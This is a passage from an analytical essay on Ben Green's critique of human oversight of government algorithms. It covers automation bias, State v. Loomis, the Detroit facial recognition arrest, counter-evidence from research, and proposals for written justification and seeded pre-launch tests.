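His argument starts from evidence that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They accept bad advice and often override good advice, and explaining how the algorithm works can make them trust its mistakes more. A rule that relies on people to catch those mistakes therefore gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a system that it would otherwise have to improve or abandon, then blame the employee who failed to correct it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the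 wrong man, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time when used alone.

Green also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, and that is the influence that worried the court.

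Some research counts against Green's pessimism about people. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied child welfare staff in Pennsylvania whose software sometimes displayed wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. Green cites this study but treats it as an exception. His evidence on harmful overrides also depends partly on what counts as a good decision. A judge who departs from a risk score may be weighing something the score was never meant to measure, though this can't excuse the racial disparities some of the studies found.

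Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Someone may also be there to explain a decision, take responsibility for it or treat the person affected with dignity. They want laws to state which of these jobs the human has. A reviewer who is poor at catching errors can still be useful in another of these roles, but that doesn't help an agency that told the public its reviewers would catch mistakes.

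*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* takes a more practical view, arguing that oversight can work if the person has the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control and the right intentions. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight but says how much is an open empirical question. The experiment with fuller prompts supports the idea that design can help. Those prompts more than halved the share of harmful requests that people approved, although people still approved 24% of them.

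Green would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works and win public approval before using the algorithm. Officials could rubber-stamp these reports too, but they would have far more time to examine each one, because an agency would write one report per system rather than make thousands of decisions a day. A seeded test before launch could supply part of the evidence. If staff caught only 17% of the planted errors, the agency would have to improve the system or the review before claiming that human oversight made the algorithm safe.
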